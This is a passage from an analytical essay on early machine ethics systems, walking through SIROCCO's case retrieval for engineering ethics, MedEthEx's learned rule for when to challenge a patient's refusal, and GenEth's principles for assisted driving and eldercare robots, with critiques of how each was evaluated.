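| Danger | Structural defects | Electrical and mechanical defects |
| How the engineer learns of it | His own inspection | The client tells him |
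| Source of the secrecy | Attorney's instruction, after the discovery | Contract, before the discovery |
| Questioned action | Telling no one but the attorney | Not reporting to the authorities |

Once it has a mapping, the program can use the operationalizations to check whether the facts that the Board tied to a provision in the stored case have counterparts in the new one. For the duty to protect the public, those facts are that an engineer knew of a danger and failed to report it. Engineer A's case contains both, so the program suggests that provision. It also suggests the provisions on confidentiality, because his client wants secrecy. Since the Board put safety ahead of confidentiality in Case 89-7, the program can point out that safety may take priority here too.

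Case 82-5 is a much less useful precedent because the Board's comment on it depends on the absence of danger, which is central to Engineer A's case. The two cases seem similar apart from what the engineer found out. The surface stage can easily miss this kind of difference, but the structural stage should catch it.

Engineer A would get a list of provisions, a list of past cases and some remarks on how they might be related. SIROCCO does not conclude that he acted unethically, or argue for or against that conclusion. He would still have to read Case 89-7 and decide questions such as whether a lawsuit makes a difference. Someone selling a building has no right to a fair trial at stake, but the owner in Case 90-5 could say that his lawyer needs to be able to hire experts without giving evidence to the other side. This is probably the best argument for Engineer A's silence, and nothing in Case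 89-7 answers it directly.

### Testing the parts of the design

The structural stage can't consider a case that the surface stage has rejected, so McLaren and Ashley (1999) tested the surface stage separately, to validate it and to see how sensitive it was to small differences in how people described a case. One encoder might write that the attorney "instructs" Engineer A to keep quiet, while another writes that he "advises" him to. If that choice changed which precedents SIROCCO retrieved, users would get advice that depended on the encoder's habits as much as on the facts.

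Another problem is that a search for the nearest case always finds one, even when it isn't near. McLaren and Ashley (2001), in *Helping a CBR Program Know What It Knows*, decided that SIROCCO should sometimes report that it had no suggestions. They added three metarules, which are rules about the program's own results, to check whether the best cases are close enough to justify advice. The metarules use progressively more knowledge of how the matching went. In experiments, the metarules improved the program's advice overall.

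I think this is one of the most sensible features of the design. An engineer who gets three weak precedents may assume, with some truth, that these are the best the profession has and rely on them, whereas one who gets no suggestions will look elsewhere or ask a colleague.

In the main experiments, McLaren tested his hypothesis about operationalizations by comparing SIROCCO with a version that did not use them. The full program was better at predicting the relevant provisions and past cases. Since both versions had the same stored cases and the same descriptions of the facts, the improvement is good evidence that the Board's links between rules and facts carry information that the facts alone do not.

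McLaren also compared SIROCCO with a full-text retrieval program, which searches the written opinions without information about operationalizations. SIROCCO again did better, which he attributes partly to the extensionally defined principles and partly to the case citations.

I find this second comparison harder to interpret because the text program worked from the Board's opinions as published, while SIROCCO needed people to encode every case by hand. Some of SIROCCO's advantage could come from the care those people took over the facts. The comparison does show whether the encoding gained anything over ordinary search, but not whether the gain was worth the labour. That depends on how much labour encoding takes, which language models have since changed. The comparison is also weak evidence about search programs that can match passages by meaning when they share few words.

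Another problem with testing SIROCCO on the Board's cases is that it may perform better on them than on a working engineer's own account. The Board writes its statements of fact for an opinion, so it has already removed most of what it considers irrelevant. In Case 90-5, the Board states that the tenants' lawsuit did not cover the safety defects, which is what makes Engineer A's silence so dangerous. An engineer describing his own situation might leave that fact out and include irrelevant details, such as his fee, his long friendship with the attorney and the properties of the concrete.

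### Why the order of events did not help

In their 2011 paper, McLaren and Ashley report an experiment testing whether SIROCCO's representation of time had helped it find relevant provisions and cases. The results were negative, but the two researchers still thought the approach was likely to be useful for representing legal stories.

The order of events can matter a great deal to a moral judgment without helping to find the right material. Engineers' cases about public safety tend to run in the same order: someone hires an engineer, who finds a problem, reports it and meets resistance. If nearly all the stored cases share this order, it can't distinguish the useful ones from the rest.

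Requiring events to match in sequence could even lead a program to undervalue a relevant case. In Case 89-7, the engineer promised confidentiality before he knew about the danger, while Engineer A received his instruction after he knew. The program would count this difference against Case 89-7, although it makes the case a stronger precedent. If safety outweighs a promise the engineer has already given, it should also outweigh an instruction he never agreed to in advance. Recognizing this requires understanding why the order matters, which can't be learned from a record of the sequence alone.

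### Agreement with the Board

The natural way to test SIROCCO is to give it the facts of a case that the Board has judged, hide the rest of the opinion, and compare its suggestions with what the Board cited. Suppose that the Board cited three provisions and the program suggests five, including two of the Board's three. Its recall, the share of the Board's citations that it found, is 2/3. Its precision, the share of its suggestions that the Board also cited, is 2/5. Researchers on retrieval often combine the two in the F-measure:

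F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In this example F is 0.5. A program can't get a high score by suggesting the entire code, because its precision would collapse.

One objection is that this measures agreement with seven engineers. Three of the five suggestions in the example count as mistakes, but one of them might be a provision that the Board overlooked or thought too obvious to mention. The program would lose points for finding it. If the Board habitually neglects some consideration, such as the interests of people who are neither clients nor members of the local public, a program that neglects it too will score well.

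The Board's position also changes. NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review Cases* warns that opinions from before 1980 are included for historical purposes and may no longer be valid, because the code and the law have since changed. An extensional definition built from all the opinions would mix old applications of a provision with new ones. Someone has to decide which applications are still valid, because comparing the facts of cases doesn't show whether an opinion is outdated.

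McLaren's hypothesis avoids part of this objection because it is about predicting which principles and cases are relevant, not about whether the Board judged them correctly. An engineer who thinks that the Board was wrong in Case 89-7, and that a promise of confidentiality should have counted for more, still needs to know about the case because her colleagues will cite it against her. She can also argue against the Board's reasons, which are published, whereas MoralDM's standard of correctness is the choice that most participants made, which gives no reasons for her to dispute.

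Conformity is also worth more in a profession than in ethics generally. NSPE describes the Board's purpose as giving impartial opinions on what the NSPE code means. The Board therefore has real authority on how the profession understands its own rules, but much less on whether those rules are right.

The reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because the choice of materials can push a user towards a conclusion. If the stored opinions always put safety first, an engineer who reads the suggestions will repeatedly see one side of the conflict. This does little harm in Engineer A's case, since the tenants could die and safety should come first. It would be more worrying in a case like 82-5, where the Board left the decision to the engineer's conscience. A good argument that no board has accepted might be the most useful thing a program could find in such a case, but SIROCCO cannot find one.

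## Learning a rule for conflicting duties: MedEthEx

In the engineers' code, public safety is "paramount", but none of the four principles of medical ethics has that priority. *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (2025) notes that the principles do not prescribe a unique resolution when they conflict. If a patient refuses a drug that would save his life, respect for autonomy is a reason to accept his refusal, while nonmaleficence and beneficence are reasons to try to change his mind.

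Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) present MedEthEx as a prototype program that advises health care workers on which action to take when their duties conflict. They hoped that a computer could infer the rule behind ethicists' agreement on particular cases. The program is unrelated to MedEthEx Online, which is used for teaching.

### Jeremy and W.D.

The team had started with simpler theories. Their program Jeremy implements hedonistic act utilitarianism, which holds that the right action is the one likely to produce the most net pleasure, counting everyone equally. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes the calculation. For each action, the user estimates how much pleasure or displeasure each person would feel and how likely this is. Jeremy turns the amounts into numbers from 2 to −2 and the likelihoods into 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, then multiplies each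 pair and adds up the products. An action that is very likely to please one person somewhat, and somewhat likely to displease another very much, scores (0.8 × 1) + (0.5 × −2) = −0.2.

Anderson and colleagues concluded that a machine could follow this theory at least as well as a person, because it calculates strictly and impartially. They rejected the theory anyway, since it can permit killing one person to save five. It also fits the patient's refusal badly, because Jeremy can record how unpleasant he would find it if the doctor kept pressing him, but not that he is entitled to refuse.

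W.D., named after Ross, works with several prima facie duties. According to *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020), it uses inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces logical rules covering all positive examples and no negative ones. MedEthEx applies the same technique to a smaller problem. Medicine has four principles instead of Ross's seven duties, and Anderson and colleagues believed ethicists agree more often there than in other fields. Health care workers would also usually have the information the program needs.

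### Putting numbers on a refusal

MedEthEx deals with one dilemma. A health care worker has recommended a treatment to a competent adult, who has rejected it. She can try again to change his mind or accept his decision as final, but she cannot force the treatment on him.

The choice depends partly on whether his decision is fully autonomous. That requires him to understand his condition and the likely consequences of refusing. He must also be sufficiently free of external constraints, such as pressure from other people or lack of money, and of internal ones, such as pain, the effects of medication or irrational fears.

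Each action gets a score from −2 to +2 on each of the three duties that MedEthEx uses.

| Score | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Respect for autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | Probably prevents severe harm | Probably improves quality of life significantly | Accepts a refusal that the worker believes is fully autonomous |
| +1 | Probably prevents some harm | Probably improves it somewhat | Accepts a refusal that the worker believes is not fully autonomous |
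| 0 | No likely effect | No likely effect | Not used |
| −1 | Probably allows some preventable harm | Probably gives up some improvement | Tries again to change the patient's mind |
| −2 | Probably allows severe preventable harm | Probably gives up a significant improvement | Not used |

The program has three parts. In the training module, an ethicist enters the scores for a case and the correct action, and the module adjusts its rule to fit. The question interface, for users who don't know the scoring system, presents a series of questions about each duty. Each answer leads to another question, a request for more information or a score. The advisor module then applies the rule to the scores and shows the user which action is preferable, if either is.

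### The learning algorithm by hand

Suppose two men have the same infection. An antibiotic would almost certainly cure it, and without the drug they will probably die. One man refuses it because of an irrational fear of medicines. The other refuses because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid him to take medicines. The doctor should try again to persuade the frightened man and accept the religious man's decision.

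| Patient | Action | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frightened | **Try again** (correct) | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| Frightened | Accept | −2 | −2 | **+1** |
| Religious | Try again | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| Religious | **Accept** (correct) | −2 | −2 | **+2** |

The two cases differ only in the autonomy score for accepting the refusal, which is +1 for the frightened man and +2 for the religious man, and this one-point difference reverses the verdict.

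Adding up the scores would not achieve this. The total for trying again is 3 in both cases, while the total for accepting is −3 for the frightened man and −2 for the religious man, so the doctor would have to keep pressing both. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* explains the Andersons' method as such a sum, but the program learns conditions under which one action *supersedes* another, meaning that the first is ethically preferable.

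These conditions use the duty differential, the degree to which one action satisfies a duty minus the degree to which the alternative does. A duty *favours* the first action if its differential is positive and the second if it is negative. For the frightened man, the differentials for trying again rather than accepting are 4 for nonmaleficence, 4 for beneficence and −2 for autonomy, written as (4, 4, −2).

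A rule consists of one or more clauses, each of which sets a minimum for each differential. One action supersedes another if the differentials meet all the minimums in at least one clause. Since differentials run from −4 to 4, a minimum of −4 excludes nothing. Here is a simplified version of the training on the two men.

1. The program starts with a single clause whose minimums are all −4. Under this rule, every action supersedes every other.
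2. The ethicist enters the frightened man's case. The positive example is that trying again supersedes accepting, with differentials (4, 4, −2). The program swaps the two actions to generate a negative example, (−4, −4, 2).
3. The rule covers both examples and should cover only the positive one. Raising the minimum for nonmaleficence to −3 is enough to exclude the negative one.
4. The ethicist enters the religious man's case. Now the positive example is that accepting supersedes trying again, with differentials (−4, −4, 3), and the negative example is (4, 4, −3). The rule gets both wrong.
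5. The clause has to exclude (4, 4, −3) but still cover the frightened man's (4, 4, −2). These differ only in autonomy, so the program raises the minimum for autonomy to −2.
6. The program adds a second clause to cover (−4, −4, 3). This clause must exclude (−4, −4, 2), which again differs only in autonomy, so its minimum for autonomy has to be 3.

The rule now reads as follows, with Δ for a differential:

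Action 1 supersedes action 2 if (Δnonmaleficence ≥ −3 and Δautonomy ≥ −2) or Δautonomy ≥ 3.

Raising the minimum for beneficence in step 3 would have worked just as well, but any rule of this form that fits the two men's cases must have the autonomy minimums −2 and 3.

Two training cases are not enough. Suppose a man has a virus that will pass by itself. He refuses a medicine that could only ease some of his symptoms, because he has heard false rumours that it is unsafe. The differentials are (0, −2, 2) for accepting his refusal and (0, 2, −2) for trying again to change his mind. Both satisfy the first half of the rule, so each action supersedes the other. Further training has to remove such contradictions.

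### The rule from four cases

Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four cases. Two were the religious man and the man with the virus, whose refusal the doctor should accept because so little is at stake. In the third, a patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months in relatively little pain, because he has convinced himself he is free of cancer. In the fourth, a man with a very large but harmless growth on his face refuses simple surgery. People have rejected him for years, and he is resigned to being an outcast. His doctor believes he is depressed. In the last two cases, the doctor should try again.

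Each case produced one clause.

| Case | Δnonmaleficence | Δbeneficence | Δautonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious man | Any | Any | At least 3 |
| Man with the virus | At least −1 | At least −3 | At least −1 |
| Cancer patient | At least 1 | Any | At least −2 |
| Man with the growth | Any | At least 3 | At least −2 |

Under this rule, the worker should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow any preventable harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit. Otherwise, she should accept it.

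The dilemma has 18 possible cases, because there are three levels of harm, three levels of lost benefit, and two levels of autonomy. Together, the four clauses select exactly one action in each case. If the refusal is fully autonomous, that action is always to accept it. The actions for the other nine cases are as follows, with the training cases in bold.

| Not fully autonomous | No benefit lost | Some benefit lost | Large benefit lost |
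|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | Accept | **Accept** | **Try again** |
| Some harm | Try again | **Try again** | Try again |
| Severe harm | Try again | Try again | Try again |

Anderson and colleagues argue that a simpler method, giving each duty a fixed weight, could not express these relationships. This is correct for their scores, because two kinds of refusal require opposite weightings. If a refusal is not fully autonomous and risks some harm but no loss of benefit, the doctor should try again. A nonmaleficence differential of 2 must then outweigh an autonomy differential of 2, so nonmaleficence needs the larger weight. If the refusal is fully autonomous and risks severe harm, the doctor should accept it. An autonomy differential of 3 must then outweigh a nonmaleficence differential of 4, so autonomy needs the larger weight.

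But this depends on the scale. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +8 instead of +2, weights of 4 for nonmaleficence, 2 for beneficence and 3 for autonomy would give the right answer in all 18 cases. Much of the difficulty arises because the scale scores full autonomy only one unit above partial autonomy.

### Did the computer discover a principle?

Anderson and Anderson believe that nobody had stated this principle before, although it was implicit in ethicists' judgments. They offer it as evidence that machine learning can discover new and useful principles in ethics. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* expresses doubt that a machine built this way deserves credit for a discovery, but doesn't develop the point.

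Much of the principle was already in the scores. Its first condition is that the refusal is not fully autonomous, which the autonomy score for accepting a refusal already records. The program had to learn that the difference between +1 and +2 matters, but people had already made the difficult judgment that a refusal based on a religious belief is fully autonomous and one based on an irrational fear is not.

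Correct answers in the 14 unseen cases are also less impressive than they sound. If the doctor should accept a fully autonomous refusal that will probably kill the patient, she should obviously accept one that risks less, which settles eight of the 14. If she should accept a refusal that loses the patient some benefit, she should accept one that loses nothing, which settles another. If she should try again when some harm and some benefit are at stake, she should also try again when more of either is at stake, which settles three more.

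The program did go beyond its training in the two remaining unseen cases, where a refusal that is not fully autonomous risks some harm in one case and severe harm in the other, but no loss of benefit. The cancer patient risked both harm and lost benefit, so a more cautious program might have required both before recommending another attempt. MedEthEx selects clauses that restrict as few duties as possible, so it dropped the condition about benefit. Its answers matched the ethicists' judgment in both cases, but they amount to one successful guess, because a rule that recommends another attempt when there is some harm must also recommend it when the harm is severe.

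Anderson and Anderson also see the rule as support for Ross's view that harming someone is worse than failing to help. The rule treats harm more seriously than lost benefit, since any harm justifies another attempt to persuade the patient, but lost benefit must be large to do so. But the program learned this from the judgments of ethicists, who said to accept the refusal of the man with the virus and challenge the cancer patient's. The rule is therefore some evidence of what the ethicists believe, but it gives no independent reason to think that they and Ross are right.

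Another problem with the claim to novelty is that the team took its correct answers largely from *Deciding for Others* (1989) by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, which already contains a general principle about refusals. According to Stanford University's course notes *Capacity and the competent patient*, the principle is that the greater and more probable the harm, the better a patient must understand and reason for his refusal to go unquestioned.

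The two principles differ. Buchanan and Brock ask whether a patient is competent to decide at all, and if he isn't, someone else may decide for him. The patients in MedEthEx are all competent, and the most they face is another conversation. The learned rule is also more exact, because it specifies how much harm or lost benefit justifies that conversation. The program seems to have produced a specification, in Beauchamp's sense, of a familiar idea.

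### Disagreement about the inputs

The method needs cases on which ethicists agree, and Anderson and Anderson believe a consensus exists for this dilemma. But Buchanan and Brock's approach was controversial. They thought a patient might be competent to consent to a treatment but not to refuse it, because refusing can be much more dangerous. Culver and Gert replied in *The Inadequacy of Incompetence* (1990) that anyone competent to consent to a treatment must also be competent to refuse it.

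This dispute does not refute the 18 verdicts, since people who disagree about when a doctor may override a refusal could easily agree about when she should raise the subject again. It is a more serious problem when it affects the scores.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* discusses a patient with severe depression who refuses electroconvulsive therapy. No other treatment has worked, and electroconvulsive therapy has helped her before, but she is now so afraid of it that she would rather die. Culver and Gert consider her choice irrational and think that doctors should challenge it. Many other theorists look only at how a patient reaches a decision, and her decision is consistent with what she currently cares about most.

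To use MedEthEx, her doctor would have to say whether the refusal is fully autonomous. If the doctor judges her fear irrational, accepting her refusal scores +1 and the program advises trying again. If the doctor judges the fear to be part of what she values, accepting scores +2 and the program advises leaving her alone. The interface can include a question about whether a fear is irrational, but the learned rule doesn't help the doctor answer it.

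Another difficulty is that full autonomy may be rare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophical theories of autonomy tend to count far too many decisions as not autonomous. A strict doctor could find some pain, pressure or misunderstanding behind almost any refusal. She would enter +1 nearly every time, and the program would recommend that she keep arguing whenever the patient risked any preventable harm.

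Anderson and Anderson expect some disagreement. They reply that ethicists agree about more than relativists admit, and that a good framework should allow for updates as people settle disputed questions. They add that scoring a contentious case may help to resolve it, or will at least show exactly where people disagree. The depressed patient is a good example, since the two sides can probably agree on every score but one.

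Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object to relying on ethicists' intuitions at all. They cite experiments in which morally irrelevant features of a situation influenced people's intuitions, and argue that professionals are probably no more reliable. They acknowledge that their evidence on professionals is indirect, because it concerns whether ethicists live up to their own beliefs. Hooker and Kim would derive rules from the consistency of an agent's reasons, but people would still have to identify those reasons.

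### Beyond one dilemma

MedEthEx covers only three duties, two actions and 18 cases. Anderson and colleagues claim to have solved the problem of conflicting duties only in a constrained domain. They planned to try the rule on other dilemmas involving the same duties and to add a duty of justice. They also planned to test the method in fields such as law and journalism, which they expected to have their own sets of duties.

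The Andersons applied the rule to one new situation, EthEl's decision whether to notify a supervisor of a patient's refusal. They treat notifying as the counterpart of trying again, so it gets a negative score for autonomy. Hooker and Kim reject the comparison. The patient may not want the supervisor to know, but in their view notifying doesn't interfere with anything he is trying to do unless it leads to something like a loss of privileges. If they are right, the scores are wrong, and EthEl will make bad decisions even with a rule that works perfectly for doctors.

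Hooker and Kim also argue that the scoring fails when more people are involved. They imagine a company that could raise its share price by giving false testimony that sends an innocent manager to prison. The violation of her autonomy must score −10,001 to outweigh one unit of benefit to each of 10,000 people, but only −2 to outweigh the same benefit to one person. They see no reason why her autonomy should matter so much more in the first case.

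The objection wrongly assumes that MedEthEx adds up benefits. Under its rule, an action that is 3 units ahead on autonomy wins no matter what the other duties favour. But the example does show a limit of the scale. Anderson and colleagues intended each score to combine the intensity of an effect, its duration and the number of people affected, but no score can exceed 2, so a large benefit to one person could get the same score as a large benefit to 10,000. This doesn't matter when only the patient is affected, but it would in a dilemma about justice, such as who gets the last bed in intensive care.

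Anderson and Anderson later acknowledged that they had assumed both the duties and the range of scores, and they planned to drop these assumptions in the work that led to GenEth.

### What the team tested

Anderson and colleagues evaluated MedEthEx by checking the learned rule against the 14 cases outside its training set. The correct answers, like the training answers, came from Buchanan and Brock and from the team's own ethicist, whose views the researchers took to reflect a general consensus. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* reports no independent panel like the one that graded Truth-Teller and no trial with doctors or patients.

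The check therefore shows that the rule reproduces one set of judgments about cases that someone has already scored. A doctor would start with a patient, not a set of scores, and nobody measured whether two doctors answering the interface's questions about the same patient would arrive at the same scores. This is a serious omission because a one-unit change in the autonomy score can reverse the program's advice. The Andersons later planned to compare a machine's answers and principles with those of a trained ethicist facing the same dilemma, but this would test the scoring only if the ethicist and the machine started from the same unscored story.

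Some recent tests of language models do not require a single correct answer. *PrinciplismQA* (2025), which is based on the same four principles, includes a case in which discharging a patient and restraining him are both clinically valid. Its rubric gives credit for identifying the conflict between principles, among other things. MedEthEx could not have trained on this case, because it needs an ethicist to specify which action is correct.

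## Building a principle in dialogue with an ethicist: GenEth

Anderson and Anderson had chosen MedEthEx's three duties and its scale before training began, so the ethicist could not have recorded, for example, that a patient's refusal put other people at risk of infection. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) presents a program that starts with no features, duties or scales. An ethicist supplies them while entering cases, and the program derives a principle by inductive logic programming, as MedEthEx did.

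The Andersons wanted these principles mainly for autonomous machines, in areas such as healthcare, assisted driving, and search and rescue. But GenEth is also a tool for analysing cases, because an ethicist uses it to work out what she thinks about a type of dilemma.

### Features, duties and principles

GenEth uses five definitions, each of which builds on the one before.

- A **feature** is something ethically relevant about an action, such as harm. An integer gives the degree to which it is present (positive) or absent (negative).
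- A **duty** is an obligation to maximise or minimise one feature. If the duty is to maximise the feature, its value is the same as the feature's. If the duty is to minimise it, the sign changes, so an action with a harm of 2 scores −2.
- An **action** is a list of its values on all the duties.
- A **case** relates two actions. It is the list of duty differentials that results from subtracting the worse action's values from the better one's.
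- A **principle** states when one action is ethically preferable to another. It has the same form as MedEthEx's rule, with one or more alternatives that each set a lower bound for every duty differential.

With n duties and m alternatives, action a₁ is preferable to action a₂ if

(Δd₁ ≥ v₁,₁ and … and Δdₙ ≥ vₙ,₁) or … or (Δd₁ ≥ v₁,ₘ and … and Δdₙ ≥ vₙ,ₘ)

where Δdᵢ is the differential for duty i and vᵢ,ⱼ is its lower bound in alternative j.

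A case in this sense contains much less information than the stories that Truth-Teller and SIROCCO work with. It leaves out the original scores, so an action that scores 1 on preventing harm when the alternative scores 0 looks the same as one that scores −1 when the alternative scores −2, although the first prevents a harm and the second only makes a serious harm slightly smaller.

The Andersons accept this loss because they want what they call the distilled core of ethical decision making. McLaren had responded to the vagueness of principles by defining them through their past applications. The Andersons doubt that anyone could list every pair of actions and say which is better, so they look for a short rule that covers the pairs. GenEth still records which cases satisfy each alternative in a principle, and a user can cite those cases to justify a decision.

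### How contradictions add features and widen scales

In the Andersons' main example, a driver is speeding, leaving the lane or about to hit something, and the car's automated control could take over.

Suppose an ethicist has so far entered only two features, respect for the driver's autonomy and keeping within the speed limit. She decides that the car should take over from a man who is speeding for no good reason, then decides that it should not take over from a man who is speeding to get a passenger to hospital. In both cases, taking control scores −1 for autonomy and 1 for the speed limit, while leaving the driver alone scores 1 and −1, so no rule based only on these scores can produce both decisions.

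GenEth can detect this contradiction. If both judgments are correct, the encoding needs a new feature or a wider scale. Here the new feature would be the prevention of imminent harm to people, because slowing the second car could hurt the passenger.

A wider scale helps when cases differ in degree. Suppose the ethicist would take over from a driver going twice the speed limit but not from one barely above it. On a scale from −1 to 1, both drivers get the same score, so she has to widen the scale and give the faster one −2.

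This makes an ethicist explain how two cases differ when she feels that they do, which is probably what makes the program most useful for thinking a problem through. GenEth is also very permissive. If she would take over from a speeding teenager but not from a speeding professor, she could add a feature for the driver's occupation, and it would learn a principle that uses that feature. The interface also lets her edit or delete a case if she decides that one of her judgments was a mistake. She can't tell from the contradiction alone which of these to do.

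GenEth also infers whether a duty is to maximise or minimise a feature. It infers a duty to maximise if the feature is present in the better action or absent from the worse one, and a duty to minimise in the opposite situation. A single case can lead to the wrong duty. If the car should take over from a driver who keeps drifting out of his lane, the better action lacks respect for his autonomy, so this case alone would suggest a duty to minimise respect for autonomy. The program asks the ethicist to confirm the features and duties, which gives her a chance to notice the mistake.

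### Learning from four driving cases

Anderson and Anderson describe six driving cases. In the table, each number is the value for the correct action minus the value for the other action. The five duties, all to be maximised, are preventing collisions, staying in the lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping within the speed limit, and preventing imminent harm to people.

| Case | Situation | Correct action | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed | Harm |
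|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | There is an object ahead, and the driver moves into a clear lane | Leave alone | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | The driver weaves in and out of the lane with nothing ahead | Take control | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | The driver is speeding to take a passenger to hospital | Leave alone | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 4 | The driver brakes for a bale of hay, and the vehicle close behind will hit the car if it brakes suddenly | Take control | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
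| 5 | The driver is far above the speed limit for no apparent reason | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | There is a person in the road, and the driver has not begun to brake | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

As in MedEthEx, the program generates a negative case from each case by swapping its two actions. The first four cases produce the following steps.

1. Case 1 introduces the first three features, each with a scale from −1 to 1, so the differentials run from −2 to 2. Every lower bound starts at −2. The negative case has an autonomy differential of −2, and raising that bound to −1 excludes it. The principle is now Δautonomy ≥ −1. Taking control always costs 2 on autonomy, so the car would leave every driver alone.
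2. Case 2 shows that this is too simple. GenEth excludes the new negative case by adding Δlane ≥ −1 to the existing alternative. That still leaves the positive case uncovered, so the program adds a second alternative, Δlane ≥ 1.
3. Case 3 introduces the features for speed and harm. The existing principle already gives the right answer, so it does not change.
4. Case 4 needs wider scales for collision and harm, from −2 to 2. Under the existing principle, the car would leave the driver alone, because his lane position is fine and taking control would reduce his autonomy. GenEth excludes this answer by adding a bound on harm to that alternative, and covers the correct answer with a third alternative about collisions.

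After four cases, one action is preferable to another if at least one of these alternatives holds:

- Δlane ≥ 1;
- Δlane ≥ −1, Δautonomy ≥ −1 and Δharm ≥ −3;
- Δcollision ≥ 1.

### The person in the road

This principle is complete because it covers all four positive cases, and consistent because it covers none of the four negative ones. These terms come from inductive logic programming and describe only how the principle fits its training cases.

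That can guarantee very little, as Case 6 shows. A person is in front of the car, the driver can't change lanes, and soon it will be too late to avoid hitting the person. The differentials for taking control are 0 for lane, −2 for autonomy, 2 for harm and 0 for collision. The first and third alternatives fail because lane and collision are both 0, and the second fails because autonomy is −2, so the principle does not make taking control preferable.

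The signs are reversed for leaving the driver alone, so lane is 0, autonomy is 2 and harm is −2. These values satisfy the second alternative, so under the principle the car should respect the driver's autonomy and let him hit the person.

The mistake comes from the bound of −3 on harm. In Case 4, GenEth had to exclude an action with a harm differential of −4, and a bound of −3 was just enough. A human student would probably have concluded from the same case that the car should take over when the driver is about to get someone hurt. GenEth restricts an alternative only as much as the training cases require. MedEthEx had the same tendency, which had helped it with its unseen cases.

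The answer in Case 6 also depends on how the Andersons scored harm. They used 1 and −1 there, but 2 and −2 in Case 4, where a vehicle hits the driver's car from behind. One might expect hitting a pedestrian to score at least as high. But with the larger scores, the principle would not give the right answer. Leaving the driver alone would no longer satisfy the second alternative, and taking control would still satisfy none of the alternatives, so neither action would be preferable.

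The four-case principle also gets Case 5 wrong. It leaves the reckless driver alone because it contains no bound on speed at all.

Training on all six cases corrects both errors. The new principle has five alternatives:

- Δlane ≥ 1;
- Δcollision ≥ 1;
- Δharm ≥ 1;
- Δspeed ≥ 1 and Δharm ≥ −1;
- Δlane ≥ −1, Δautonomy ≥ −1, Δspeed ≥ −1 and Δharm ≥ −1.

According to Anderson and Anderson's summary of the principle, staying in the lane is important, the car should avoid collisions and harm to people, and it should prevent speeding unless the driver may be trying to save a life. They add that six cases cannot cover everything and that more cases would refine the principle.

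Some of the remaining gaps are serious. Suppose someone steps into the road and the driver swerves out of his lane to avoid her, while the automated control could only pull the car back into the lane and hit her. Taking control is better by 2 on lane, which satisfies the first alternative, but leaving the driver alone is better on harm, which satisfies the third. Each action is therefore preferable to the other, which in GenEth means they are equally good.

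One more training case would fix this, but somebody has to think of it. MedEthEx had only 18 possible cases, so its builders could check them all, but the scales in the driving example allow 18,225 combinations of differentials. GenEth can suggest what type of case might refine the principle further, which should help, though the ethicist still has to recognise a bad answer.

The principle's readable form is an advantage here. If someone asked why the four-case principle would let the driver hit the person in the road, the program could cite the second alternative and Case 1, in which a driver moves into a clear lane. The questioner could then easily see that Case 1 is a bad precedent for not braking.

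### The Ethical Turing Test

Anderson and Anderson evaluated GenEth with what they call an Ethical Turing Test. Ethicists and the program answer the same questions about dilemmas, and the program passes if a significant number of its answers match theirs. The Andersons do not say how many matches count as significant.

The test had 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains:

- reminding a patient to take medication;
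- treatment reconsideration, which is MedEthEx's question of whether to challenge a patient's refusal;
- search and rescue;
- assisted driving.

About 60% of the questions were training cases. In the driving domain, for example, six of the eight questions were the cases described above. The other two were about a driver who is slightly over the speed limit and a driver who brakes for a bale of hay when nobody is behind them.

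Five ethicists took the test, which produced 140 answers. They agreed with the program on 123 of these, or about 88%. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. Two of the others disagreed with the program on three dilemmas each, one on four and one on seven. All five agreed with it on 17 of the 28 dilemmas, and a majority agreed with it on each of the other 11.

Agreement was less clear on treatment reconsideration than in the other three domains. The Andersons find this encouraging, because a machine is less likely to work alone in such an ethically sensitive area. But they had built MedEthEx on this same dilemma, believing that ethicists agreed about it. In a later interview, *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Susan Anderson still describes it as one where "the ethics is clear".

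The Andersons expect that agreement would improve if they reworded the questions to emphasize the ethical features. It probably would, but the test would then measure something narrower. An ethicist who reads a plain story has to decide what matters in it, and may disagree with the program because she noticed something the encoding omits. If the question tells her which features to consider, her answer can only test how the principle weighs them.

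### From a principle to a robot

The Andersons also used GenEth to develop a principle for a robot that cares for an elderly person. An earlier robot, which they describe in *Scientific American*, used a principle to decide how often to remind a patient to take medication. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (2018), which the Andersons wrote with the roboticist Vincent Berenz, reports running the newer approach in both a simulated robot and a real one.

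Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, explain how the robot chooses an action. It represents its situation as ten yes-or-no perceptions, such as whether its battery is low, whether it is time for medication and whether the patient has refused it. A decision tree, which the program learned from the project ethicist's examples, converts these perceptions into scores for each of six actions on seven duties. The robot can charge itself, remind the patient, engage her in some activity, warn her that it will notify an overseer, notify the overseer, or return to its waiting position. It uses the principle to rank these actions and performs the best one.

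MedEthEx left the scoring to a doctor, but here the robot's decision tree does it. The tree has to score a refusal of medication from the ten perceptions, none of which records why the patient refused. The robot therefore can't distinguish a patient with an irrational fear from one with a religious objection, the distinction that reversed MedEthEx's advice.

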